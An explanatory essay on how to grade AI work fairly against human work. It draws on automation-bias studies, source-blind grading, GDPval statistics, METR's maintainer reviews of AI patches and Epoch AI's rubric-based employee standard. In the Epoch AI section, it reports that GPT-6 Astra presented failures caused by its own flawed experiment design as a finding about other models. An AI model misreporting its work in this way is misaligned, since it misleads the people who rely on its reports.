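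Trust in an AI can lead experts to accept its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

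Experience helped in other studies too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. With only 30 ratings in each group, this doesn't prove that experienced readers are immune, and Dratsch and colleagues' results suggest they aren't. Experience can also make people too reluctant to accept good advice. The ear specialists with professorships accepted the AI's recommendation less often than junior doctors did, and when they rejected it, their final diagnosis was correct only 42% of the time.

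Seeing another answer can influence people more when there is no agreed way to tell whether an answer is right. Fogliato and colleagues found that seeing the AI output early raised the share of flagged findings that radiologists reported from 64% to 73% for findings on which experts often disagree, but made almost no difference for clearer ones. They looked for this pattern only after seeing their main results, so it needs confirmation. The model graders showed a similar pattern, with an average shift of 0.05 points for code reviews and about 0.3 for creative writing, factual answers and summaries. Factual answers don't fit the explanation well, though, because they should be easier to check than creative writing.

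How firmly people hold to their first answer seems to depend on what revising it would imply. The reviewers in Liu and colleagues' experiment could raise their scores without admitting a mistake, because a technical fault had hidden the real result. Unlike reviewers at a real conference, they also had no fellow reviewers who might see them change their minds. The radiologists would have had to accept that they had misread an image they had just examined, with only a score and a red triangle to persuade them. Everett and colleagues' physicians were also revising their own work, but the model explained its reasoning and commented on theirs, so they had something to check besides its disagreement.

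## Grading human and AI work without knowing who made it

A grader who knows that an AI wrote a report may search harder for mistakes, or may forgive weak passages because the report took only minutes to produce. Either reaction changes the score of the same report. Source-blind grading prevents this, as long as the grader can't work out who made the report.

Hiding the source can help or hurt AI. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper that compared AI-written reviews of unpublished research papers with reviews by well-paid human experts. Former journal editors preferred the AI's reviews in the large majority of cases. If they couldn't recognise the AI's writing, enthusiasm for AI can't explain their choices. To measure how much knowing the source matters, an evaluator can reveal it to a random half of the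 graders. If the AI's work wins 70% of comparisons among graders who don't know the source and 60% among those who do, knowing the source lowers the AI's win rate by 10 percentage points.

### Setting up the grading

Suppose a company wants its managers to grade 50 reports on possible shop locations from its analysts and 50 on the same locations from an AI agent. It first removes anything that identifies the author, including file names, document properties and phrases such as "as an AI model", and puts all the reports into the same file format. But it shouldn't rewrite them to hide differences in style, because clear writing is part of what the managers are grading.

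If the managers see two reports on the same location, the company should randomize which one comes first. Suppose managers favour whichever report they read first, so that the first of two equally good reports wins 60% of the time. An agent whose reports always came first would then seem better than the analysts. Randomizing the order would return its win rate to 50%, although the order would still affect individual verdicts.

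Several managers should separately grade the same reports, for at least part of the set, so the company can see how often they agree. None of them should have written a report or run the agent, because they would recognise their own side's work.

The company also has to decide whether managers compare two reports or score each one alone. Comparing is easier because a manager doesn't need a fixed idea of what 7 out of 10 looks like, and an omission in one report stands out beside the other. But the result depends on how good the analyst's report is, and differences in style are more noticeable side by side. Scoring each report alone can show whether it is good enough to use, provided the managers keep the same standard throughout.

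Even a careful grader can find it difficult to keep the standard fixed. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging eight entries in a three-day AI safety contest, seven of them in one long evening. A script showed that Schipper's standard had dropped by three quarters of a level. This is only one judge's experience, but hiding names wouldn't have prevented the drift. Source-blind grading also can't stop a grader from anchoring on the work itself. A confident but wrong sales forecast can change a manager's idea of what sales are plausible, whoever wrote it.

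After the managers submit their grades, the company can ask them to guess whether a human or an AI wrote each report. Each pair contains one of each, so random guesses would be right half the time. If the managers are right 80% of the time, the blinding may have failed, but they may also be assuming that the worse report is the AI's. Asking them the reasons for their guesses helps show which explanation is right.

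### GDPval and the clues in style

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used source-blind comparisons to test AI on paid office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work and supplied the reference deliverables. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the 1,320 tasks, other experts from the same occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took them over an hour on average.

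Every model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about 2,000 hours of expert time if the graders made each comparison separately. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original October 2025 results, where graders judged its deliverable as good as the expert's or better 47.6% of the time.

This measure counts ties in the model's favour, so a model that matched the experts would score above 50%. If graders called 10% of comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly, for example, the model would score 55%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6%, so it was slightly more than 2.4 points short of matching the experts.

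The number of comparisons also makes the result look more precise than it is. If all 1,980 verdicts were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 2 points either way. But the nine verdicts on a task all involve the same human deliverable, so one poor piece of human work could give the model nine wins. If the nine verdicts always agreed, the margin would be nearly 7 points, the same as for 220 verdicts. The true margin is between the two.

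Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style and content unchanged, and they warned that experts might still have worked out the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs also contained stray black squares. Graders were right to mark these down as a fault, but anyone who had seen them before could have recognised the model.

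Prompting GPT-5 to check its documents eliminated the squares and raised its win rate by 5 points. Most of that gain probably came from better documents, though graders may also have found the source harder to guess.

Even perfectly blinded graders could disagree about how much appearance should count. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. An accountant who cares mainly about the figures might rank the two models differently from one who has to present those figures to a client.

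Scores have risen a lot since October 2025. In updated GDPval results, the top model matched or beat the experts in roughly 74% of comparisons. Newer models are harder to compare on GDPval. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for one of its 2026 models, lists dozens of benchmark results but none for GDPval.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, has adapted the benchmark and reports Elo ratings, which are calculated from the results of head-to-head contests, as in chess. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so by the usual Elo formula it would win about 44% of contests between them. The difference between two models' ratings doesn't show whether either is better than a human expert.

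### What 71% agreement means

GDPval's graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, whereas two people choosing at random between two deliverables would agree half the time.

To see what it implies, suppose that one deliverable in each pair is really better, that graders never call a tie, and that each grader independently picks the better one with probability q. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

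q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

and q is about 0.82. Each grader would be wrong almost one time in five. These errors don't cancel out when an evaluator averages thousands of verdicts. They pull the win rate towards 50%, because a model that usually deserves to win has more wins to lose by mistake than losses to escape:

| Share of comparisons the AI deserves to win | Share it wins with these graders |
|---|---|
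| 30% | 37% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 63% |
| 90% | 76% |

On these assumptions, a measured win rate of 74% would correspond to a true rate of about 87%. A model with a win rate near 50%, like Claude Opus 4.1, would hardly be affected. Grader errors can therefore make a clearly better model look only moderately better than human experts, and can also understate the experts' lead over a weak model.

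The assumption that one deliverable is really better is often false in office work. If one grader prefers the clearer layout and another the more detailed analysis, neither has made a mistake. In that case, 74% is how often experts prefer the AI's version, and there is no separate true rate at which that version is better. The disagreement behind GDPval's published 71% agreement rate must come from some mixture of error and taste, but the two can't be separated using that rate alone.

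More graders per comparison would reduce the errors but not the differences in taste. If q is 0.82 and errors are independent, the majority of three graders would be right about 92% of the time, and the majority of five about 96%.

If enough tasks are available, an evaluator with a fixed budget can estimate a model's average performance best by using one grader per task. For example, 660 verdicts on 660 different tasks give a 95% margin of error of about 4 points for a win rate near 50%. Using the same number of verdicts on 220 tasks, with three graders each, gives a margin of between 4 and 7 points, because graders tend to agree on the same task. Several graders per task are worth the cost when the evaluator needs a reliable verdict on a particular piece of work or has to know how often graders agree.

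Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model grader, which agreed with human graders 66% of the time, only 5 percentage points less than the humans agreed with each other. But if the assumptions above hold and the model's errors are independent of the humans', the model would be right about 75% of the time, compared with 82% for a human. Patwardhan and colleagues recommended expert graders and did not consider the model a full substitute.

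### Maintainers who didn't know whose code they had

In METR's March 2026 study, four maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, judged each patch on its own. They reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would review contributions to their own projects, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR told them that people had written some of the patches but not which ones. It also removed debugging files that the agents had left behind, to avoid penalising the agents for them. Those files could also have revealed which patches came from agents.

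The maintainers turned down about 15 of the 47 human patches, though on average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to something they would accept. Standards differ between maintainers and may have changed since the projects adopted the patches.

METR reviewed 296 AI patches. Its counts for the five models add up to 265 patches that had passed the automated tests, and the remaining 31 match the number of failed patches that maintainers looked at as a separate check. For the main results, METR counted every AI patch that failed the tests as rejected, without asking a maintainer. The AI acceptance rate was about 35 points below the test score before METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, and 24 points below after the adjustment.

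The difference is even larger when METR converts the results into time horizons. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 50% time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts. These horizons are rough, because they rely on OpenAI's time bands and few of the benchmark's tasks are very short or very long, but the choice of grader clearly made a large difference.

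Some rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions, so a 24-point gap doesn't mean that the tests missed a serious bug in one in four patches. To see whether the maintainers' strictness about final details explained the result, METR also counted a patch as successful if the maintainers rated it more than 80% of the way to acceptance. The AI scores were still roughly half the test scores.

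Hiding who wrote each patch left two other influences on the grades. Knowing that the patches had passed tests may have made the maintainers less likely to look for hidden bugs. This affects human and AI patches alike, but it favours the AI if its patches contain more bugs that the tests don't catch. Recognising an old human patch would favour the humans. If maintainers recognised and accepted five of the 47 human patches, they would have accepted about 27 of the other 42, or 64%, and the human acceptance rate METR used for comparison would have been 4 points too high.

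METR also checked whether seeing one patch changed the verdict on later patches for the same bug. Maintainers reviewed the patches in waves, and no bug appeared twice in the same wave. If seeing earlier attempts had made them stricter, acceptance rates should have fallen from wave to wave. After accounting for the model and the bug, METR found that acceptance rose by 1.6 percentage points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7.

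The check found no evidence of drift but doesn't rule it out, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6 points per wave to a rise of about 9. A maintainer who saw six patches for one bug would have seen the last patch five waves after the first, so even a modest change per wave could add up to a large change. The check also can't detect drift within a single wave, when a maintainer reviews many patches for different bugs in a row.

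### Adjusting for strict reviewers

METR adjusts an AI's acceptance rate by dividing it by the human rate. In its example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 34/68, or 50%. This means maintainers accept the model's patches half as often as human ones, and that comparison needs no further assumptions. To conclude that half of the model's patches are good, and that maintainers rejected some of them by being too strict, we would also need to know how often maintainers accept bad patches.

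Suppose that a share g of the patches is good. Maintainers accept good patches with probability s and bad ones with probability f. Their overall acceptance rate is then

a = gs + (1 − g)f

and the share of good patches is

g = (a − f) / (s − f)

METR's division gives the right answer if maintainers never accept a bad patch (f = 0) and all the human patches are good (s = 0.68). If maintainers instead accept 10% of bad patches, the answer is (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or about 41%. Dividing by 0.68 treats the bad patches they accept as good.

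This correction is too large for METR's study, however. It assumes that maintainers reviewed every patch, whereas METR automatically rejected those that failed the tests. Maintainers could wrongly accept only a patch that they saw. If a share T of the patches passes the tests, and no good patch fails them, the formula becomes

g = (a − Tf) / (s − f)

With T at 60%, the estimate is (0.34 − 0.06)/(0.68 − 0.10), or about 48%. The tests have already removed many bad patches, so maintainers have fewer to accept by mistake.

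The other assumption concerns the human patches. A project may have accepted a poor fix years ago because it was urgent, or the fix may no longer meet its standards. If only 90% of the human patches are good, maintainers must accept good patches more than 68% of the time, and METR's division makes the AI look better than it is. The table shows the effect of each assumption on the same 34% acceptance rate:

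| Bad patches that maintainers accept | AI patches that maintainers review | Human patches that are good | Estimated share of good AI patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any share | All | 50% |
| 10% | All | All | 41% |
| 10% | The 60% that pass the tests | All | 48% |
| 10% | The 60% that pass the tests | 90% | 43% |

METR's separate check gives some evidence about the first column. Maintainers looked at 31 patches for 27 bugs. All the patches had failed the tests, and METR found a valid patch for only one of the bugs. So maintainers seem to have been good at recognising broken code. But these patches were not a random sample, and a patch that passes the tests but contains a subtle fault would be harder to catch. An evaluator could measure f directly by adding deliberately faulty patches that still pass the tests.

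The small number of human patches matters more than any of this. With 47 patches, the 95% confidence interval for the maintainers' 68% acceptance rate runs from about 55% to 81%. Dividing 34% by each end of that interval gives a range of 42% to 62%. METR acknowledges that its error bars leave out this uncertainty. With 200 human patches and the same acceptance rate, the range would be about 46% to 55%.

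These corrections change the estimate for a single model more than the comparison between models. If the same maintainers review patches from two models under the same conditions and METR divides both results by 68%, the model with more accepted patches still has the higher score. METR needs the human patches only to compare the models with people.

### Epoch AI's employee standard

Comparing an AI's work with a human's can't show whether the AI's work is good enough to use. An agent's report on where to open a shop might beat a human analyst's because the analyst left out the rent, but still recommend a site with no customers. The agent's report might also lose to an excellent one and still be good enough to use.

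The two questions can lead to very different figures. In the same month as GDPval's 47.6%, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reported on a test in which 40 judges decided whether AI work on freelance projects would satisfy a reasonable client. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on only 2.5% of its tasks. Much of that gap is probably because the projects were unusually complex and included game development and product design. The result is also a poor guide to current agents, which are far more capable.

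Epoch AI applied this kind of standard to its own work in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including interactive data tools and research on data centres. Each model received its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

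The graders used a rubric, a list of requirements that an employee's work would also have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of those requirements, which doesn't mean they finished 65% of the tasks. Hong and colleagues stress that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the models' work on every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it would do so 60% of the time.

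The rubric also shows what went wrong, which a win rate can't. GPT-6 Astra designed a pilot experiment that gave the models being tested too few tokens, the units of text they can produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still put too much information into a graph, while one of the organisation's designers produced a simple and clear one.

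In November, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the employee standard on average, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models were roughly level on Epoch AI's general index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, but not the employee standard.

The graders probably knew that they were judging AI work. Hong and colleagues don't describe any source-blind grading in their summary of the October results, and every scored entry came from a model. In the project's forerunner, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents parts of his own job and judged the results himself. Epoch AI's *Researcher, Evaluations*, a job advertisement for someone to test models on office work, gives one person the job of designing the rubrics, running the models and assessing their output. Both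 examples suggest that the graders knew the source, but they don't prove how Epoch AI graded the October and November tasks.

Knowing the source could bias the scores in either direction. Employees may be stricter with a system that might replace them, or more lenient because its work took so little effort. A detailed rubric limits this bias on requirements that are easy to check, such as whether a graph shows its units, but helps less with requirements such as clear communication. Hiding which model produced each entry would at least prevent graders from favouring one AI company over another.

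Epoch AI's choice of tasks also affects the scores. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing it makes sense if the aim is to study what AI still can't do. But if they had kept it as a twelfth task with equal weight and Fable 5.1 had scored full marks, the model's average would have risen from 65% to about 68%. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the average could stay flat while AI takes over more of the work.

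These results are hard to relate to human performance without employees' scores. Hong and colleagues define 100% as the level at which Epoch AI could hand a task over to AI, but human work doesn't always meet such a standard, as METR's maintainers found. If Epoch AI's staff typically met 90% of the requirements on their first attempt, a model that scored 65% would be at about 72% of the human level.

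Epoch AI could find out by having employees do some of the tasks under the same conditions and mixing their work with the models' before grading. Graders could then assess the work without being told who made it, and still judge whether it is good enough to use. The employees' scores would also provide a human baseline. In a small organisation, though, graders might well recognise a colleague's chart. Work by new employees or outside contractors would be harder to identify, but their unfamiliarity with Epoch AI's style would probably lower the human score.

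## Combining independent judgement with review

Source-blind grading stops a grader from favouring or punishing the AI, but the grader still has to judge whether the work is correct. A manager who has never researched a town may not notice that a report on opening a shop there uses the wrong rent. A manager who has already chosen a site on the high street may mark down a good case for the retail park. Reading the agent's report before thinking about the town saves a manager hours of research, but the manager may then overlook whatever the agent left out.

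### The trade-off

A grader who doesn't know where to look can miss an error in polished work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a bathroom design by GPT-5.5 that included a good-looking picture of the room. GPT-5.5 had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to depict was misshapen and untextured. Someone who had done such a job would probably have opened the 3D model first. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators tended to prefer dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

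*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) measured a similar weakness in a model grader. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, the grader gave an average of 1.7 points too many to proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points out of 7. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written rubrics for spreadsheet tasks. A model grader passed 42.6% of wrong answers when the rubrics were based only on the task and the original spreadsheet, and 29.5% when they came from a system that had also seen how the correct spreadsheet differed from the original. That system also had better instructions, so knowing the solution may explain only part of the gap.

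However, graders don't always need to be able to solve a task. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, and their verdicts on individual steps were right more often than the steps themselves. This is a low bar, because if 70% of the steps are correct, a grader that approves every step is right 70% of the time.

There is less evidence that solving a task first makes people reject good alternatives. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's students stuck to their own calorie estimates, and graders may stick to their own solutions too, but nobody seems to have randomly assigned human graders to solve a task before marking it. Automatic checkers do reject valid solutions. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined 16 AI-written checkers that did this. For eight of them, the model that wrote the checker had tested it only on solutions that the faulty rule already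 allowed, so the tests could not reveal the problem.

Reading an AI's answer first helps mainly when the answer is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points overall. The gain was 17.4 points on the 46 questions the AI had answered correctly. On the other 76, it was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, and people often adopted a wrong answer.

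### Solving first, then grading

In the most demanding procedure, a grader receives the request and its source files, completes the task unaided and submits a version that cannot be changed later. The grader reads and scores the unlabelled output only after submitting. This keeps the grader from copying the agent's omissions and shows the grader where the task is difficult.

The researcher Anson Ho worked in roughly this way when he tested whether agents could do his job at Epoch AI. He chose three tasks that people there had already completed, most of them from his own work. He therefore knew what each task involved, but he might also have preferred the existing version for reasons of taste.

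A grader can guard against this by deducting marks for a difference only after naming the requirement that the output breaks. If the agent recommends the retail park and the manager chose the high street, the manager has to find a fault in the agent's reasoning or figures before deducting marks. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how well models grade university-level proofs, told its human experts to judge whether an argument was sound, not whether it resembled the reference solution. An unusual but complete proof could therefore get full marks.

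Solving a task before reviewing an answer also doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) asked models questions about medical images, then hid each wrong answer and had the model try again. In 79% of cases, the new answer was compatible with the original mistake. Human graders should have less in common with an AI than a model has with itself. But two analysts who learned the same faulty method could still make the same mistake while working separately.

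### Writing the rubric before seeing any output

A cheaper option is for experts to decide what a good answer needs without producing one. They read the request and source files, list the requirements and weight each one. A different expert checks the list, and the evaluator freezes it before anyone sees an output. Freezing the list prevents graders from adjusting the standard to suit work they like.

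Combining independent judgement with review also makes use of what experts know. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users to write criteria for AI advice, first from the request alone and again after reading three AI answers. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians set precise limits, for example on the added sugar in a breakfast cereal. The lay users cared more about whether the advice was affordable and easy to follow.

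Reading the answers then changed the experts' criteria. Neither the dietitians nor the teachers had written any criteria about visual layout beforehand, but afterwards the dietitians averaged 1.4 and the teachers 1.8. Some new criteria described features of the answers they had read. When one answer began by saying whether a food was a good choice, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should do this. Such a criterion favours any system that writes like the one whose answer the expert read.

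Other additions filled real gaps. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling only after an AI had recommended them. No group spent the extra time thinking without reading any answers, so the study can't show how many of the new criteria depended on reading them. But people often can't foresee every way an answer might fail. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls the resulting changes "criteria drift" and reports that participants needed criteria to grade outputs but had to grade outputs to discover their criteria.

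An evaluator can reduce this problem by trying the rubric on practice outputs that won't count towards the results. *EngiWorld* (2026) tested its automatic checkers of engineering work in a similar way. Task authors decided from the requirements which test solutions should pass, and a second person reviewed those decisions without seeing the checker's results. After repairs, the checkers accepted all 96 sampled reference solutions and all 85 alternative ones. They also rejected every flawed submission, but these were easy to catch because they were either empty or reported results without the supporting files.

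Practice outputs should come from several sources. Hasanbeig and colleagues revised some of their rubrics using attempts by three different models. AI reviewers examined 19 of these revisions and judged that 11 improved the rubric and four made it worse. At least one revised rubric accepted a mistake that all three models had made. The official solution was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks, so a rubric based on one trusted solution can also be wrong. These tasks were unusual, though, because the three models' attempts had prompted a change that a single model's attempt had not.

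If graders discover an important requirement after the freeze, the evaluator can add it, regrade every output and publish the scores under both versions. Readers can then see whether the new requirement changed who won.

### Independent-first review with both judgements kept

In independent-first review, a grader locks in a score before seeing another person's score or an AI's comments, then records a final score and a reason for any change. The evaluator can use the first scores to measure agreement and calculate averages, and the final scores to decide whether each piece of work is good enough.

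The main risk is that graders ignore good advice, as the veterinary radiologists seem to have done, so what they see at the second stage matters. Le and colleagues had laypeople judge whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. People who saw the evidence for and against each price, but no prediction, were more accurate than those who saw an AI's prediction and the evidence behind it. They also agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often, though they disagreed slightly more often with its correct ones. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), showing people evidence or search results as they checked facts did not make them less accurate on questions that the AI got wrong.

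After scoring a report, a manager could therefore see a comment such as "the rent on page 4 is for a smaller unit" before seeing a score such as "this report deserves 55". The manager can check the comment, but can do little with the score except copy it.

The review form can also discourage corrections. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked AI-made labels corrected significantly fewer of them when they had to supply the right label for any they rejected. Graders should be able to report an error without having to fix it.

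Some exposure to AI output may do little harm. The human judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) started seeing AI-written summaries of proofs after they had graded several hundred. Their agreement with the AI's verdicts did not change significantly. But the proofs and the judges' experience may also have changed, so withholding the summaries for a random half of the proofs would have been a stronger test.

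### Separate panels for solving and grading

An evaluator can have one panel complete the tasks and another grade the results. The solvers never see an AI output, so their times and scores can also serve as a human baseline. The graders have no solution of their own to defend, but can consult the solvers' work if they are unsure whether a figure is right.

This fails if graders treat the solver's answer as the only correct one, so it helps to show them several different solutions. *RefGrader* (2025), which uses models to grade competition mathematics, sorts its reference solutions into groups and compares each new proof with the most similar group. A human panel could likewise keep two reports as references, one arguing for the high street and one for the retail park.

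Separate panels still share errors if all the solvers come from the same firm or use the same faulty source. Graders may also misunderstand why a solver made a choice. Solvers can prevent this by leaving short notes on the choices they considered essential.

### Independent scores followed by discussion

Two graders score the work separately and write down their reasons, then meet to discuss their differences. The discussion lets a grader who found an error show it to one who missed it. *QEDBENCH* used two independent experts per problem where possible and a third to settle disagreements.

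Suppose each grader misses a particular error 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, both overlook it 4% of the time, and exactly one of them finds it 32% of the time. Discussion can correct the miss when one grader has found the error and persuades the other, but it can't help when both have overlooked it, because neither knows there is anything to discuss. If graders tend to miss the same errors, both will overlook the error more than 4% of the time.

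Matching scores can also conceal disagreement. *Plausibility as Failure* describes a case in which all the graders gave an answer the same score, but one thought it was out of date, another incomplete and another off topic. Graders should therefore compare their reasons on at least a random sample of the work they agree about. The evaluator should keep the scores from before the meeting, since a confident or senior grader may win an argument without being right.

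### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have a stricter version of independent-first review. A fingerprint examiner compares a smudged print from a crime scene with a suspect's clear one, but the clear print can suggest details that aren't in the smudge. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, an FBI examiner wrongly matched a print to an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield. The examiner had reinterpreted five of the seven points first marked on the crime-scene print to fit Mayfield's. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on working in a fixed order partly because of this case.

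Under ordinary sequential unmasking, examiners document the crime-scene print before they see the suspect's. They can then change their notes as much as they like, as long as they record the changes. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, argued that recording a biased change makes it visible but doesn't prevent it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, also limits the changes. They suggested several ways to do this:

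- Cap the number of changes, perhaps as a share of the original notes.
- Let examiners add to their notes but not delete anything.
- Have examiners rate their confidence in each judgement beforehand. They can revise tentative judgements, but changing a confident one requires a blind review by someone else, or isn't allowed at all.

Dror and colleagues suggest that if an examiner makes many tentative judgements about a print, several people should assess it separately and agree on a description before any of them sees the suspect's print.

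*Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) reports what 170 examiners changed when software made them mark the crime-scene print before comparing it with another. Examiners had added or removed details in 90.3% of the cases where they declared a match. Nearly all of these matches were right, so a change is not in itself a sign of bias. A second look can reveal real details, especially if the first was hurried.

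In the study's only false match, the examiner made unusually large changes and added almost all of the matching details after seeing the second print. A rule that allowed additions but not deletions would not have prevented this error. A cap on changes or a review of late additions might have, but one case is not enough to choose between them.

The method could be adapted for grading an agent's report:

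1. The manager reads the request and the raw data, then notes the figures and risks that a good report must cover, with a confidence rating for each.
2. The manager reads the unlabelled report and scores it.
3. The manager sees any rival report, earlier score or AI comment, and can freely revise only the tentative judgements.
4. A second manager, who has not seen the material from step 3, reviews any change to a confident judgement.

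*Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of the method that puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. An earlier score should therefore come last, since it is easy to copy and gives little information about the work. The weakness of the whole procedure is that a confident first judgement can be wrong, and the limits then make it harder to correct.

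### What solving first costs

GDPval's averages give an idea of the time required. If grading takes one hour, one verdict on each of its 220 tasks takes 220 hours. If every grader first solves a seven-hour task, the total is 220 × 8 = 1,760 hours. In a faster design, graders score all 220 outputs without solving the tasks, and new graders then solve and grade a random 44 tasks, which takes another 352 hours.

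One hour is a low figure for grading. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts averaged 109 minutes the first time they graded a task, and the experts who wrote the tasks reported an average of 404 minutes to complete one. The table uses both sets of figures:

| Design | At 1 hour to grade and 7 to solve | At 109 minutes to grade and 404 to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Grade all 220 without solving | 220 hours | 400 hours |
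| Solve and grade all 220 | 1,760 hours | 1,881 hours |
| Grade all 220, then solve and grade 44 | 572 hours | 776 hours |

At the wages Patwardhan and colleagues used, the three designs would cost about $19,000, $98,000 and $39,000. Someone who has just solved a task should need less than 109 minutes to grade it, which slightly favours the designs that include solving.

Solving a task before grading adds proportionally less time when an evaluator tests many models. If solving takes seven hours and grading each output takes one, solving first multiplies the grader's total time by eight for one model but only doubles it for seven. However, the grader then sees seven answers to the same task, and the earlier ones may influence the later verdicts.

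Task length also complicates sampling. Half of GDPval's 220 tasks take five hours or less, but the longest takes 100 hours. An evaluator who draws that task can't swap it for a shorter one without making the sample less representative. A better approach is to sort the tasks into length bands beforehand, draw some from each, and weight the results by the number of tasks in each band.

### Correcting the average with a small sample

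With a simple random sample, the 44 solved tasks can correct the average for all 220. Let yᵢ be the score for task i from a grader who had not solved it, and zᵢ the score from one who had. The corrected average is

m = (1/220) Σ yᵢ + (1/44) Σ (zᵢ − yᵢ)

The first sum covers all 220 tasks and the second only the 44. Suppose the ordinary graders give an average of 70 across all the tasks and 72 on the 44, while the graders who solved the tasks give an average of 64 on the same 44. The average difference is −8, so the corrected average is 70 − 8 = 62. This is lower than 64 because the 44 outputs happened to be slightly better than the rest.

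The method assumes only that the difference on the 44 tasks is typical of all 220, so the ordinary scores don't need to be accurate. The evaluator therefore has to choose the 44 at random and get a result for every one. If graders give up on the hardest six, the remaining 38 are no longer a random sample. The fresh graders must not have seen the outputs or the earlier scores. The evaluator should also choose both groups at random from the same pool of experts, or the difference may show only that one group was stricter.

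The correction also treats the scores of graders who solved the task as the standard. If those graders unfairly reject alternative solutions, the correction makes the average score less accurate. An evaluator can check for this by asking a third expert to review the cases where the two graders' scores differ most and decide which grader was right.

For these 220 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about

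1.96 × s × √(1/44 − 1/220)

where s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two scores. If s is 15 points, the margin is 4 points either way, so a bias of 8 points would be clear. Halving the margin would take about 109 solved tasks, or 872 extra hours instead of 352.

The design works much less well for single win-or-lose verdicts. If the two graders agree 71% of the time, as GDPval's graders did, and the AI wins about half of its comparisons, the margin of error is about 14 points. Using only the 44 new verdicts would give a margin of 13 points, because the disagreements between graders add more noise than the larger sample removes. Keeping the ordinary verdicts but giving them less weight reduces the margin only to about 12 points. An evaluator using this correction should collect detailed scores or average several verdicts per task.

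*SecRespond* (2026), which tests how agents respond to computer break-ins, used a blind sample to check its model graders, though not to correct them. A security expert graded work on 60 randomly chosen checkpoints without seeing the models' scores. The expert's scores and the models' scores differed by 0.15 points on average, and the models were slightly stricter. This is good evidence that the models applied the rubric as an expert would. But the expert used the same rubric, so the check would not reveal requirements missing from it.

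### Choosing a design for the claim

Evidence that an AI matches an expert may not show that it saves time. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that GPT-5 finished GDPval tasks 90 times as fast as the experts. But once they included the time to review its work and redo the tasks on which it didn't beat the expert, the gain was 12%. With GPT-4o, people would have lost time. These figures were calculated from averages, not measured on people working this way, and they probably understate the savings, because work that loses to an expert's can still be usable.

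When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", and rated about 29% bad or catastrophic. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so if all its winning and tied deliverables were usable, at most about 18% of its work was unfit for use. For a company that only needs acceptable work, this is a much better result than the win rate suggests.

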